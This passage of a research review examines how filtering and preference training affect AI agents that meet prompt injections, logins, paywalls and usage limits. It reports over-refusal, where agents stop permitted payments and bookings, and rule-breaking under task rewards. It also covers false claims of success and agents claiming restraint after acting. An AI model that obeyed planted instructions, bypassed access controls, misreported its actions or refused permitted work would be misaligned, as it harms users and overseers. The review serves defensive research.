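The incident fits the idea that training agents to complete tasks makes them push past limits, but it fits several other explanations equally well. Andrew's prompt, the OpenClaw software and the model's general eagerness could each have contributed, and one case is not enough to show which of them did. ASD warns that agents may find shortcuts that technically achieve an objective, but it does not attribute this behaviour to a training method.

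The run would still be a problem in a training set. A success judge that checked whether the user had gained places in the classes he wanted would pass it. A compliance filter that searched the log for refused requests would find none at the cancellation step, because the booking system accepted the cancellation. To reject the run, the filter would need a rule that customers may cancel only their own bookings, which the gym's software didn't enforce.

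## Policy-Verified Self-Training: filtering for success compared with filtering for compliance

A compliance filter needs a way to identify forbidden actions. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu used a fixed program for this and trained copies of one model on its own runs, filtered in different ways. Published tests of released models don't offer this comparison. Filtering for compliance was hardly better than filtering for success. Violations fell sharply only when Yu also used the violating runs as examples of what not to do.

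### Planted instructions and a fixed checker

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its tasks came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), where an agent uses tools in a simulated bank, travel agency or office to carry out a user's request. The benchmark combines each request with several attacks. In each attack, something the agent will read, such as a bill or an email, contains a planted instruction to do another job first, for example to send money to the attacker. One program checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and another checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

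Yu set aside 30% of the user tasks for testing and had the model attempt each remaining task four times with every attack, and also without any attack. This produced 2,351 scored runs. Testing used the same attacks as training.

Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of the three settings, and a compiler turned each policy into rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler in which a language model proposes rules from the policy's sentences and a program repairs or rejects the defective ones. Defects were common. The language model once turned the sentence "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. A compliance filter with that rule would have discarded every run in which the agent looked up a customer.

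Under the finished rules, the agent may pay only a recipient whom the user named or who already appears in the account history, and it may book only a hotel the user named. Text that reaches the agent through a tool never counts as the user's words, so the checker refuses a payment to someone named only in a planted instruction. Yu replayed every stored run through the checker and counted a run as violating if the checker would have refused at least one call.

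### Two filters with nearly the same result

Yu then built two training sets from these runs, with at most eight runs per task. The success filter produced 181 runs and the compliance filter 158. The table gives results on the test tasks, under attack and with nothing blocking the agent's calls. "Seeds" is how many times Yu repeated the training with different random settings, and ± gives the standard deviation across those repetitions.

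| Training | Seeds | Violating trajectories | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Success filter | 1 | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Compliance filter | 3 | 28.8% ± 2.0 | 5.5% ± 1.2 | 40.2% ± 3.3 |

The two filters' violation rates differ by 2 points, about as much as the compliance filter's own results vary, and the success filter has only one repetition. The experiment therefore doesn't show which filter prevents more violations. The drop from 37.2% to 30.8% could also be partly chance, but the data show no sign that the success filter made violations more common.

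The compliance filter's effect varied by setting. In one repetition, it cut violations from 38% to 13% in banking and from 45% to 26% in travel, but left them at 35% in the office tasks, which make up most of the test. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the filter lowered violations from 37.3% to 31.4%.

A filter on conduct can affect an agent's skill much more than this. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught a model to train other models by fine-tuning it on stronger models' runs. The model scored 26 out of 100 when the runs were filtered only for a good outcome, 31 when they were filtered only for good practice and no cheating, and 53 when both filters were used. Those scores measure ability and not rule-breaking, but they are a reason to doubt that a stricter filter must make an agent less capable.

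### Why the success filter did not raise violations

Under the selection formula, a success filter makes forbidden actions more common only if runs containing them pass the judge more often than other runs. Here, runs with forbidden actions passed much less often and made up 71 of the 570 successes (12%).

Yu doesn't report how many of all 2,351 runs violated the policy. If a third did, slightly below the rate on the test tasks, then about 9% of the violating runs would have succeeded (71 of 784), compared with 32% of the compliant ones (499 of 1,567).

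An agent that obeys a planted instruction works on the attacker's task and may never return to the user's. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks lowered the completion rate for user tasks by 10 to 25 percentage points in most of the models they tested in 2024. Obedience doesn't explain all of those failures. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the planted text sometimes overwrites information the agent needs, such as the details of the bill it is supposed to pay, and then the run fails whatever the agent does. Whatever the cause, the success filter keeps fewer violating runs as long as violations and failures tend to occur together.

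The true share of violations among the successes is lower still, because in 26 of the 71 the checker wrongly refused an action the user had requested. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the rule against unknown recipients forbids the payment because the recipient's account number appears only in the bill and not in the user's request. The compliance filter therefore wrongly removed 26 runs, along with 45 that probably deserved removal.

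Weak imitation also kept the two filters close together. A model that copied the successful runs perfectly would violate the policy in about 12% of its runs, and one that copied the compliant runs perfectly would never do so. The trained models got to 30.8% and 28.8%. Each had moved only about a quarter of the way from the starting rate to the rate in its training data. (This is a rough comparison, since the test tasks were different and the limit of eight runs per task changed the mix.)

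Success and compliance overlapped even more in the simulated airline help desk. Of the successful runs, 179 of 189 (95%) were free of violations when nothing blocked the agent's calls, and 151 of 152 (99%) were when the checker did. A compliance filter has almost nothing to remove here. The judge's check of the final database helps to keep successful runs free of violations, but the choice of model also matters, so a developer can't rely on the type of judge alone. When a larger model, gemma-4-26B, did airline tasks without a checker, 17 of its 98 successful runs broke a rule.

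### Violating runs as negative examples

Both filters discard the runs in which the agent broke a rule and failed, which in this experiment was most of the rule-breaking. Preference optimisation uses them. The version Yu chose is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It trains on pairs of outputs for the same task, one chosen and one rejected, and minimises

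loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] )

π is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π₀ is the probability under a copy frozen before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, as in Yu's experiments, the loss falls to 0.49 if the chosen output becomes ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely.

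Yu started from the compliance-filtered model and built 113 pairs of runs. In each pair, the chosen run was a compliant success and the rejected run was a violating attempt at the same task, cut off right after the first call the checker would have refused. Yu also trained comparison models whose rejected runs came from other sources.

| Rejected runs | Share that violate | Seeds | Violating trajectories after training | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
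|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating runs | 100% | 3 | 10.3% ± 0.9 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| Any failed runs | 55% | 3 | 20.2% ± 2.8 | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 1 | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Failed runs without a violation | 0% | 3 | 31.9% ± 0.9 | 6.5% | 41.0% |

The last row is the most informative comparison because that model had the same kind of preference training, with the same choice of good runs, yet its violations stayed about where the compliance filter had left them. So the improvement to 10.3% comes from what the rejected runs contained, not from preference training in general. The rows in between fit this too. Interpolating linearly between 31.9% when none of the rejected runs contained violations and 10.3% when all of them did gives 20.0% when 55% did, and Yu measured 20.2%.

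The comparison is somewhat uneven. There were only 73 pairs without violations, compared with 113 with violations, and banking accounted for six of the 73 but 30 of the 113. To test whether the number of pairs mattered, Yu retrained on 73 of the violating pairs, which gave a violation rate of 6.2% in a single repetition. Even 28 pairs brought the rate down to 17.3%. The different mix of settings could still account for part of the gap.

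Training against successful attacks prevented them almost completely but left more than twice as many violations. Those labels mark a run as bad only if the attacker's goal came about, so they miss forbidden calls that achieved nothing. (They also include attacks that the policy fails to forbid, such as a payment to someone already in the account history.)

The training carried over only partly to new situations. Violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0% under differently worded attacks. When Yu trained the model only on banking and travel tasks, violations in office tasks fell from 34.8% to 16.7%. Most of that drop came from two tools that travel and office tasks share, for sending emails and creating calendar events. Forbidden file deletions, which had no counterpart in the training data, rose from 3.9% to 8.3% of runs. By analogy, rejecting runs for violations at CAPTCHAs might do little to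 improve how an agent behaves at paywalls.

Yu recommends leaving the checker on after training. It stops the remaining forbidden calls, and with the trained model it intervened in 8.8% of runs instead of 39.2%.

### Fewer forbidden payments and fewer permitted ones

After preference training, the agent behaved better and completed a slightly higher share of user tasks than before any training, but completion varied by setting. In one repetition, it rose from 35% to 46% on office tasks but fell from 33% to 17% on travel tasks. On travel tasks that required the agent to change something, it fell from 64% to zero.

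Part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding restricted tools. Forbidden payments fell from 91.1 per 100 trajectories to none, but permitted payments also fell, from 24.4 to 2.2. In the travel tasks, new calendar events, which the users wanted, fell from 16.7 to none. The agent's use of unrestricted tools hardly changed; it created files about as often as before.

The payment figures somewhat overstate the loss to users. Some of the 24.4 permitted payments were ones an attacker had requested, to recipients the policy happens to allow. The share of banking tasks completed also stayed at 40%. The missing calendar events were a real loss, because both travel test tasks that required a change needed a calendar event.

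Avoidance was most extreme at the airline help desk, where the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations after preference training. It had no violations and still passed 31.7% of its runs, down from 40.0% before this stage but above the untrained model's 21.7%. An agent that changes nothing can pass whenever the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so a fairly good success rate doesn't rule out that the agent has stopped acting.

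*Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similarly misleading improvement in tests of tool use. A DeepSeek model seemed safer under a prompt that encouraged it to use tools, but its average number of tool calls also fell from 3.4 to 1.8, and it made none in 35% of the interactions. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers counted only interactions with tool calls. Tests of how agents behave at logins or paywalls need the same correction, because an agent that stopped opening unfamiliar websites would have no violations.

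Other preference training shows the same trade-off. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models on pairs of agent runs for safety, helpfulness, or both. Across all of these cases, the safety and helpfulness scores lay close to a single downward-sloping line, with safer models being less helpful. Training for both at once gave results on the same line, even though the data included runs that scored well on both, such as ones in which the agent gathered information and then offered the user clear options.

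### Permitted and forbidden uses of one tool

Yu attributes the avoidance to the training data. None of the safe training runs included a permitted payment. The only payments in successful runs came from the task with the bill, and the checker had rejected them. The data therefore fitted the rule "never pay anyone" as well as it fitted "never pay a stranger". A model can only learn the narrower rule if it sees payments in both chosen and rejected runs.

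The same applies to logins. An agent is allowed to sign in with an account that the user gave it, but not with a password it found in somebody's files. If every login in the training data is a rejected one, the agent may stop signing in and fail many tasks that users are entitled to have done. Avoiding all CAPTCHAs would do less harm, because an agent seldom has permission to solve one.

An agent can stop using a tool even when its training data includes both permitted and rejected uses. Yu's data contained 25 permitted calendar events in travel, but the agent still stopped creating them. Yu then rebuilt the pairs so that no tool had more than twice as many rejected uses as permitted ones. Overall task completion rose to 43.9%, with violations at 11.0%, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required a change.

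The training method may partly explain the avoidance. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the chosen and rejected outputs, so it can fall while the chosen output becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that this happens most when the two outputs are similar. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Agent runs can also be very similar, since a permitted payment and a forbidden one may differ only in the account number. Yu added a term to the loss that rewards copying the chosen run, which should limit the problem, but did not test whether the problem had caused the avoidance. Razin and colleagues had more success removing overly similar pairs than adding such a term.

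A further test by Yu suggests that the agent did learn to distinguish permitted from forbidden calls for some tools. It used 41 situations in which the agent could call a restricted tool on either a permitted or a forbidden target. Before training, the agent made the forbidden call in 56% of them and the permitted call in 20%. Afterwards it made the forbidden call in none and the permitted call in ten (24%), all of which were payments or emails. It never booked a hotel or created a calendar event, even when allowed to. The result for forbidden calls is slightly inflated because 13 of the 41 situations also occurred in the rejected training runs.

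Yu recommends a quick check before training, which is to replay the original model's successful runs and look for requested actions that the checker refuses. This check revealed the 26 wrongly refused runs, though Yu trained with the faulty rules anyway. For logins, the equivalent mistake would be a rule that forbids entering any password, even when the user asked for it.

### When breaking the rule helps the agent succeed

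The most important limit on applying these results to access barriers is that the violations differ. Most forbidden calls in AgentDojo serve an attacker and don't advance the user's task, whereas getting past a CAPTCHA or paywall often does. Runs that violate the policy may therefore succeed more often than compliant ones, in which case filtering for success and filtering for compliance would have opposite effects.

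Suppose a hypothetical agent circumvents a paywall in 20% of its runs. It succeeds in 60% of those runs and 30% of the others. Circumventions then make up a third of the runs that pass a success filter and none of those that pass a compliance filter. If training moved the agent's circumvention rate a quarter of the way towards the rate in its training data, the success filter would raise it from 20% to about 23%, and the compliance filter would lower it to 15%. The near tie between Yu's two filters is therefore not evidence that the choice between them is unimportant at barriers.

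In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) studied a case where breaking the rule does help an agent get more work done. The agent has to complete computing jobs and is allowed only a limited number of requests to an outside service, but nothing stops it from sending more. This resembles a usage quota, except that a real quota would usually block the agent. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with online reinforcement learning and tested each version in 48 attempts with the limit in place.

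| Training | Broke the limit | Finished within the limit | Used a larger allowance when given one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| Reward for work done | 75.0% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Same reward, minus a penalty for any violation | 8.3% | 91.7% | 93.8% |

Rewarding the model only for its work nearly tripled the violations, even though the prompt stated the limit. In a separate experiment, only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, but after 128 updates the model broke the limit for gain in 97.9% of its attempts at such tasks.

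The last column shows what happened when Shen gave the agent the same jobs with permission to send more requests. The model trained with the penalty used that permission more often than the untrained model did. It had learned to stay within its limit rather than to avoid the outside service, so a trade-off like the one in Yu's travel tasks is not inevitable.

Shen's experiment still does not test self-training on filtered successes, and its tasks were designed so that some violation always earned more than the best permitted strategy. In practice, when a paywalled article has an open copy elsewhere, the permitted route may work just as well. The results of the two experiments are consistent in principle, however, since violations fell where they coincided with failure and rose where they earned a higher reward.

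A checker for websites would also be much harder to write than Yu's. In AgentDojo, a call to the payment tool includes the recipient's name, which the checker can look up in the user's messages. On a website, the agent clicks and types, and the checker would have to recognize when a click answers a CAPTCHA or when the text on a page was meant for subscribers. Yu also measured violations with the same rules used in training, so a model that had learned to break the policy in ways the rules overlook would appear compliant. A separate program measured the drop in successful attacks, so these overlooked violations are unlikely to explain the main result.

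Both of Yu's filters require success, so neither would keep a run in which the agent correctly stopped without finishing the task. Some developers already select runs differently. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a pipeline for agents that use the command line, in which a language model reviews each run. It rejects runs that bypass the prescribed interfaces, even successful ones, and keeps well-conducted runs that end at an obstacle the agent could not resolve.

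## Changing what is kept: path penalties, step masking and credit for stopping

A compliance filter removes runs that break a rule, but like a success filter, it also removes runs in which the agent was right to stop. Developers can instead penalise individual actions, train on only some of a run's steps, or give credit for stopping. Researchers have tested all three on simulated tasks, but not on real logins, paywalls or CAPTCHAs.

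### Five runs at one login

A trade association publishes its membership figures in an annual report that only members can open. A user asks an agent for last year's figure, and the agent makes five attempts:

1. It looks for the figure elsewhere, finds nothing, and says that the report is behind a login.
2. It asks the user to sign in, but nobody is there to answer.
3. It finds the same figure in a public register.
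4. It gets past the login without permission and gives the correct figure.
5. It never gets past the login, but invents a figure and says it comes from the report.

| Run | Success filter | Compliance filter | Compliance filter that also credits stops | Step masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop | Discarded | Discarded | Kept | Kept, but the model may not learn the stop |
| 2. Hand-over | Discarded | Discarded | Kept | Kept, but the model may not learn the request |
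| 3. Permitted alternative | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 4. Circumvention | Kept | Discarded if detected | Discarded if detected | Kept whole |
| 5. False claim | Kept if the judge believes it | Kept if the judge believes it | Discarded if the developer checks the claim against the log | Kept whole if the judge believes it |

The third run shows that the figure was publicly available, so the agent in the first run stopped too early, even if its report was honest. A developer who had only the first run could not have known this. With several attempts per task, the developer can choose to credit a stop only when no other attempt found a permitted route. This check will still miss routes that every attempt overlooked.

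### A penalty for the action, a reward for the result

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes a training method for agents that make phone calls on people's behalf. Such an agent might have to call only during business hours, or complete a bank's identity check before discussing an account. The agent can often break these rules and still succeed, sometimes faster, so a reward for completing tasks gives it no reason to follow them.

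Li and Shi keep that reward and add a second score for individual actions. A fixed program checks each action against the rules and the situation in which the agent took it. A forbidden action incurs a penalty, and a required one, such as completing the identity check, earns a credit. Training applies the penalty or credit to the text the model wrote for that action, which changes how likely the model is to take it, while the reward for the result applies to the whole run. Training scales the two scores separately before combining them, because rare penalties could otherwise have little effect.

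The second score lets a model learn from tasks on which every attempt fails. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from differences between attempts at the same task. If the total reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the result, Φ is the score for actions and β is its weight, then the variance within a group of attempts is:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts fail, or all succeed, the first and last terms are zero, so the model can learn only from differences in the agents' conduct. Suppose four attempts fail at a login, and in one the agent tried a password it had found in somebody's files. If that attempt scores −1 for conduct and the others 0, the usual comparison with the group average gives it an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. The model learns not to try the password, even though that attempt failed like the others.

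Li and Shi tested a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, on TerminalBench's command-line tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B five times with the penalty and five times without it.

| | Reward for the result only | With the penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

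The difference in completed tasks is well within the variation between training runs. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not become safer by doing less. But both versions failed about nine tasks in ten, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty would hurt a capable agent's performance. The comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether rewarding results had made the agent more destructive.

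### When the penalty stands alone

A penalty without a reward for the result can teach an agent to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a larger model to prove theorems using only a penalty for steps that produced errors. Its success rate fell to about zero in all three training runs, because a model that attempts nothing makes no errors. They call this the inaction trap. When they added credit for progress, two of three runs still collapsed and the third reached full success.

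They draw four design rules from their experiments, which would apply to access barriers roughly as follows:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can check, not a lack of progress. A developer could penalise entering a password that the user never supplied, but shouldn't penalise being stuck at a login.
2. Keep the reward for the result as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, such as asking the user to sign in.
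4. Make sure the model sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and that it cannot earn the credit by a trick.

One of their experiments, which involves something close to a permission check, shows why the fourth rule matters. To change a protected file, the agent first had to read an access-control file and request access. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt included the rule. Every method based on rewards alone failed completely, because training cannot reward an action that the model never takes. After a single demonstration of the correct procedure, the agent succeeded on all the test tasks. Likewise, an agent that never asks for a hand-over may need to see examples before credit for asking can have any effect.

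Under the fourth rule, Li and Shi also warn against using a language model to detect violations. In a customer-service test, using a fixed program to detect them reduced violations to 0.38 per attempt. When the model judged its own conduct, the figure stayed at 0.94 and the agent completed no tasks, even though the model caught every violation and only about 6% of its flags were wrong. On real websites, where few rules are easy to program, developers may have to rely on such judges.

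The main difficulty in applying this method to access barriers is that Li and Shi chose rules an agent can follow while still completing the task. For example, an agent can call during business hours and still settle the bill. But at a login with no permitted alternative, an agent that follows the rule fails the task, so the reward for completing the task works against the penalty for breaking the rule.

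### Why an honest stop needs its own credit

An invented example, in which an agent meets a login, shows the effect of the penalty and the credit. Circumvention succeeds 60% of the time, and a search for a permitted alternative succeeds 30% of the time. The judge accepts a false claim of success 31% of the time, the rate at which GPT-4o accepted failed runs in the OSReward test. A completed task earns a reward of 1, and circumvention subtracts 0.5 whether or not it succeeds. The table gives the average reward for each response.

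| Response | Reward for the result only | With the penalty | With the penalty and a credit of 0.5 for an honest stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumvent the login | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Claim success falsely | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Search, then stop honestly if nothing turns up | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Stop at once | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The penalty alone makes circumvention unattractive, but lying then earns slightly more reward than an honest search. If no permitted alternative exists, an honest search earns nothing and lying earns by far the most. Adding credit for stopping makes honest conduct earn the most. The agent still has a reason to search before it stops, because stopping earns less than completing the task. With a credit of 1, stopping at once would earn as much as searching, and the agent might no longer look for alternatives.

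### Keeping a bad step in view without copying it

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* takes a different approach and decides step by step what the model should imitate. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses runs by coding agents. A critic, here Claude 4 Sonnet, labels each step in a failed run as good, unnecessary or harmful. Training then minimises

loss = Σ wₜ × (−log of the probability of step t, given everything before it)

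where the weight wₜ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. The harmful step remains in the text the model reads, so the model can learn how to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Successful runs keep a weight of 1 throughout.

The researchers used 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model and tested each version seven times on SWE-bench Verified.

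| Training data | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 7.0% |
| All runs, nothing masked | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked in failed runs | 32.2% |
| All runs, harmful steps masked everywhere | 29.4% |

Masking the failed runs improved skill by a modest 1.3 points over the ordinary success filter (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). The test did not measure rule-breaking.

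The method doesn't mask steps in successful runs, so without changes it would not address the successful circumvention in the fourth run at the association's login. The last row of the table is closer to what a developer would need, but masking lowered performance there. The critic's errors may partly explain this. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones, and about 40% of the steps it called harmful were not harmful.

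The critic is also instructed to compare each step with the shortest correct path to a solution, which is the wrong test for this purpose. When the figure is behind a login, the shortest path may be to bypass the login, so the critic could approve the circumvention and label an honest stop harmful. Developers would have to give it the access rules as well.

Masking might not be enough even with a perfect critic. If the agent gets past the login at step 12 of a 20-step run, masking that step still leaves the eight that follow. From those, the model learns to read the members' report, extract the figure and present it without mentioning how it got there. This doesn't directly make circumvention more likely, but it teaches the model to use the access that circumvention gives. If reinforcement learning follows, a model that makes better use of forbidden access will succeed more often after gaining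 it, which strengthens the reward for trying to get in. Earlier steps can also contain the plan to get past the login, which is the kind of trace that survived filtering in the reward-hacking experiments.

An agent recovers from a coding mistake by fixing the bug, but recovering from a circumvention would mean leaving the page, telling the user and looking for a permitted source. Developers could mask everything that depends on the forbidden access and train only on runs in which the agent recovers this way. Nobody has tested whether this works better than discarding the whole run.

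Another way to use part of a run is to keep only its beginning. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-Grained Evaluation* (Logeswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks a web task into requirements, such as the city and dates of a hotel booking, and keeps each run up to the point where it has met the most requirements. Of 150,000 runs, about 16,000 were complete successes, but about 65,000 had a usable beginning. The researchers name bot detection as one cause of failure.

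If an agent stops after meeting only some of a task's requirements, Logeswaran and colleagues rewrite the task to include only the ones it met, and edit the agent's reasoning to match. If an agent searched for hotels and truthfully reported that a login blocked the booking, its attempt could become an example of a completed hotel search. A model trained on that example would learn to get as far as the login, but not to recognise it as a reason to stop.

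### Filters for conduct and results together

In RSI-Dojo, Gao and colleagues found that filtering runs by both conduct and results roughly doubled the score achieved by filtering on results alone. The conduct filter removed runs with detected cheating or known bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training method without examining failures. The results filter removed runs whose final model was no better on the target task.

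The gain from combining the conduct and results filters came mostly from three of the four tests. On BFCL, a test of using software tools, the model scored 95 with both filters, 46 with the conduct filter alone and 33 with the results filter alone. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the model trained with both filters scored zero. Gao and colleagues explain that runs on hard mathematics tasks rarely produced an improvement, so the results filter left few examples.

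Most of the habits the conduct filter removed were poor technique, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing cheats. It does show that training on runs with good results can teach an agent bad technique. To use both filters on runs that meet a barrier, a developer would have to count an honest stop as a good result.

### Teaching an agent when to stop

To credit correct stops, developers need tasks on which stopping is correct. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) creates them automatically. The researchers had three models complete each task, then removed the tools that appeared in every successful run. This produced 1,036 impossible tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample. The nine models tested wrongly carried on in 23.5% to 73.9% of the impossible tasks, depending on the model.

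About 6% of these tasks can still be completed, so training on them would reward some mistaken stops. The method also needs a fixed set of tools, which an agent on the open web doesn't have.

It can also be unclear whether a blocked route makes a task impossible. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes an agent that can use the mouse and program code. About 10% of the tasks in two standard desktop benchmarks are supposed to be infeasible, but the agent can complete some of them by changing a setting through code when the button for it is missing. The benchmarks count these completions as failures. Using code is a permitted alternative if the button is missing by accident, but it circumvents a restriction if an administrator removed the button to stop people from changing the setting. The training data for *OS-Helix* contains no tasks of this kind, because every task begins with a goal the agent can reach.

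Two papers from July 2026 describe ways to train language models to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a reasoning model a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a valid refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a probability p of being right gets an average reward of 2p − 1 by answering, so it should refuse when p is below one half. Because untrained models rarely refuse, the method also creates examples of refusal from failed attempts, by cutting each one just before its final answer and adding a statement that the model cannot solve the problem.

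A developer could treat the false claim at the association's login in the same way, by cutting off the run before the invented figure and adding a truthful report. The report must match what the agent did, since training on an inaccurate one could teach the model to write "I found no other source" without having looked, which is also dishonest. The reward scheme would also need to penalize circumvention, which otherwise receives a reward of 1 whenever it produces the right answer.

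*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) sets the credit for abstaining separately for each question, for agents that answer using a search tool. The researchers first estimate how often the model gets the question right. The credit is roughly one minus that rate, so it is about 0.2 for a question the model answers correctly 80% of the time and about 0.7 for one it answers correctly 30% of the time. The credit falls if the model abstains more often than expected during training.

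Using this method at a barrier could give the agent too little credit for stopping. If the agent gets past a login in 90% of its attempts, its estimated success rate is 90%, and an honest stop earns a credit of only 0.1. To prevent this, the estimate would have to count only successes that the agent achieved with permission.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, chose not to reward stopping because they feared it would make the agent give up too soon. They trained a customer-service agent on three kinds of broken task: those it could finish by trying again, those that required another tool, and those that were impossible. Training raised the agent's success rate on new tasks with faulty tools from 20.1% to 26.4%, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown it learned when to stop.

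The faults included rate limits and authentication errors, some of which disappeared when the agent tried again. An agent that has learned to persist after authentication errors might also persist after a deliberate refusal, unless it has been trained to tell the two apart.

A filter that credits stops also has to check what the agent did before it stopped. In the AgentAbstain tests, Liu and colleagues found that in 115 of the runs where the agent should have abstained (2.6%), it acted and then claimed to have held back. A check of the agent's actions caught 98 of these. In another 17.8% of these runs, the agent failed to act and gave no explanation. Crediting those runs would teach the agent to leave users without an answer or a reason.

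Some agents may need little new training to stop when they should. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested agents on flawed instructions, such as a request to save a file by pressing the delete button. Some agents mentioned the conflict but carried on. The researchers told the agents to check each instruction first. They also shifted the model's internal activity towards stopping whenever it resembled activity seen during conflicts. For one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, correct stops on contradictory instructions rose from 9% to 84%, while success on ordinary steps fell by one point. The instruction to check would be easy to adapt to logins, but the internal adjustment would work only if the model internally represents a lack of permission.

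### Agents that give up too easily

The main objection to crediting stops is that agents may learn to give up on tasks they could and should finish. Some evidence supports this concern. In SCOPE, 81 refusals greatly improved the agent's safety, but a larger share of refusals lowered its success rate. In Yu's experiment, training against runs with violations also made the agent avoid permitted payments.

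Even a small tendency to give up could make an agent fail many tasks, because most tasks involve no barrier. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks run into a login and the agent learns to stop correctly at 20 of them. If it also gives up on 3% of the other 950, it loses about 28 tasks it would otherwise have completed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the agent would have done by circumventing the 20 logins.

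*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests for both kinds of error. It includes four versions of each task, with the same tools and similar steps: an ordinary harmless task, one that looks risky but is authorised, one that looks routine but is not authorised, and one that is openly harmful. A failure counts as over-refusal, rather than an ordinary mistake, only if the agent refused, stopped or avoided a necessary action while a safe way to finish still existed.

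They tested 17 systems on 1,000 sets of four tasks. The table shows some of the results, including those for two safeguards they added to GPT-5.5.

| System | Completed authorised tasks that looked risky | Stayed safe on unauthorised tasks that looked routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with GuardAgent | 18.2% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with a trained calibrator | 57.8% | 99.5% |
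| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5.5 almost never did anything unsafe on the unauthorised tasks, but it failed most of the authorised ones that looked risky. Some of those failures were ordinary mistakes rather than refusals. Still, for 16 of the 17 systems, the most common way to get a matched pair wrong was to fail only the authorised version. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many authorised tasks, so an agent can avoid unsafe actions without failing as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 did.

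GuardAgent writes a program that checks the agent's use of tools, and it made GPT-5.5 slightly safer and less useful. The calibrator is a separate model that rewrites the agent's reasoning just before it acts. Yang and colleagues trained it to leave sound reasoning alone, redirect plans that lead to forbidden actions, and restart authorised work that the agent was about to refuse. Across ten systems, the calibrator raised completion of the risky-looking authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the routine-looking unauthorised ones by 5.4 points.

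This is the best evidence here that developers can reduce over-refusal without giving up caution. Its matched tasks could also serve as a template for training data that pairs permitted logins with forbidden ones, which Yu's results suggest an agent needs. However, the AgentBoundary tasks cover topics such as cybercrime in a simulated environment, and none of the results show how well a model would learn to tell permitted from forbidden access at real logins.

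### Who decides what is permitted

All of these methods need someone to label actions as permitted or forbidden. Li and Shi chose their penalties by hand. In AgentBoundary, the simulated environment contains the facts that determine who authorised what, and human reviewers accepted the contrast between the authorised and unauthorised versions in 98% of the task sets. On a real website, the people affected may disagree about which actions are permitted.

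A subscriber might give an agent her password and ask it to fetch an article from a site whose terms forbid automated access. She can let the agent use her password, but she cannot waive the site's rule. AgentHeal's policy allows an agent to sign in with credentials the user supplied, so its success rule would accept this run unless another part of the policy forbids it. A publisher writing the filter would probably reject the run, while the subscriber may see no difference between using the agent and using her browser.

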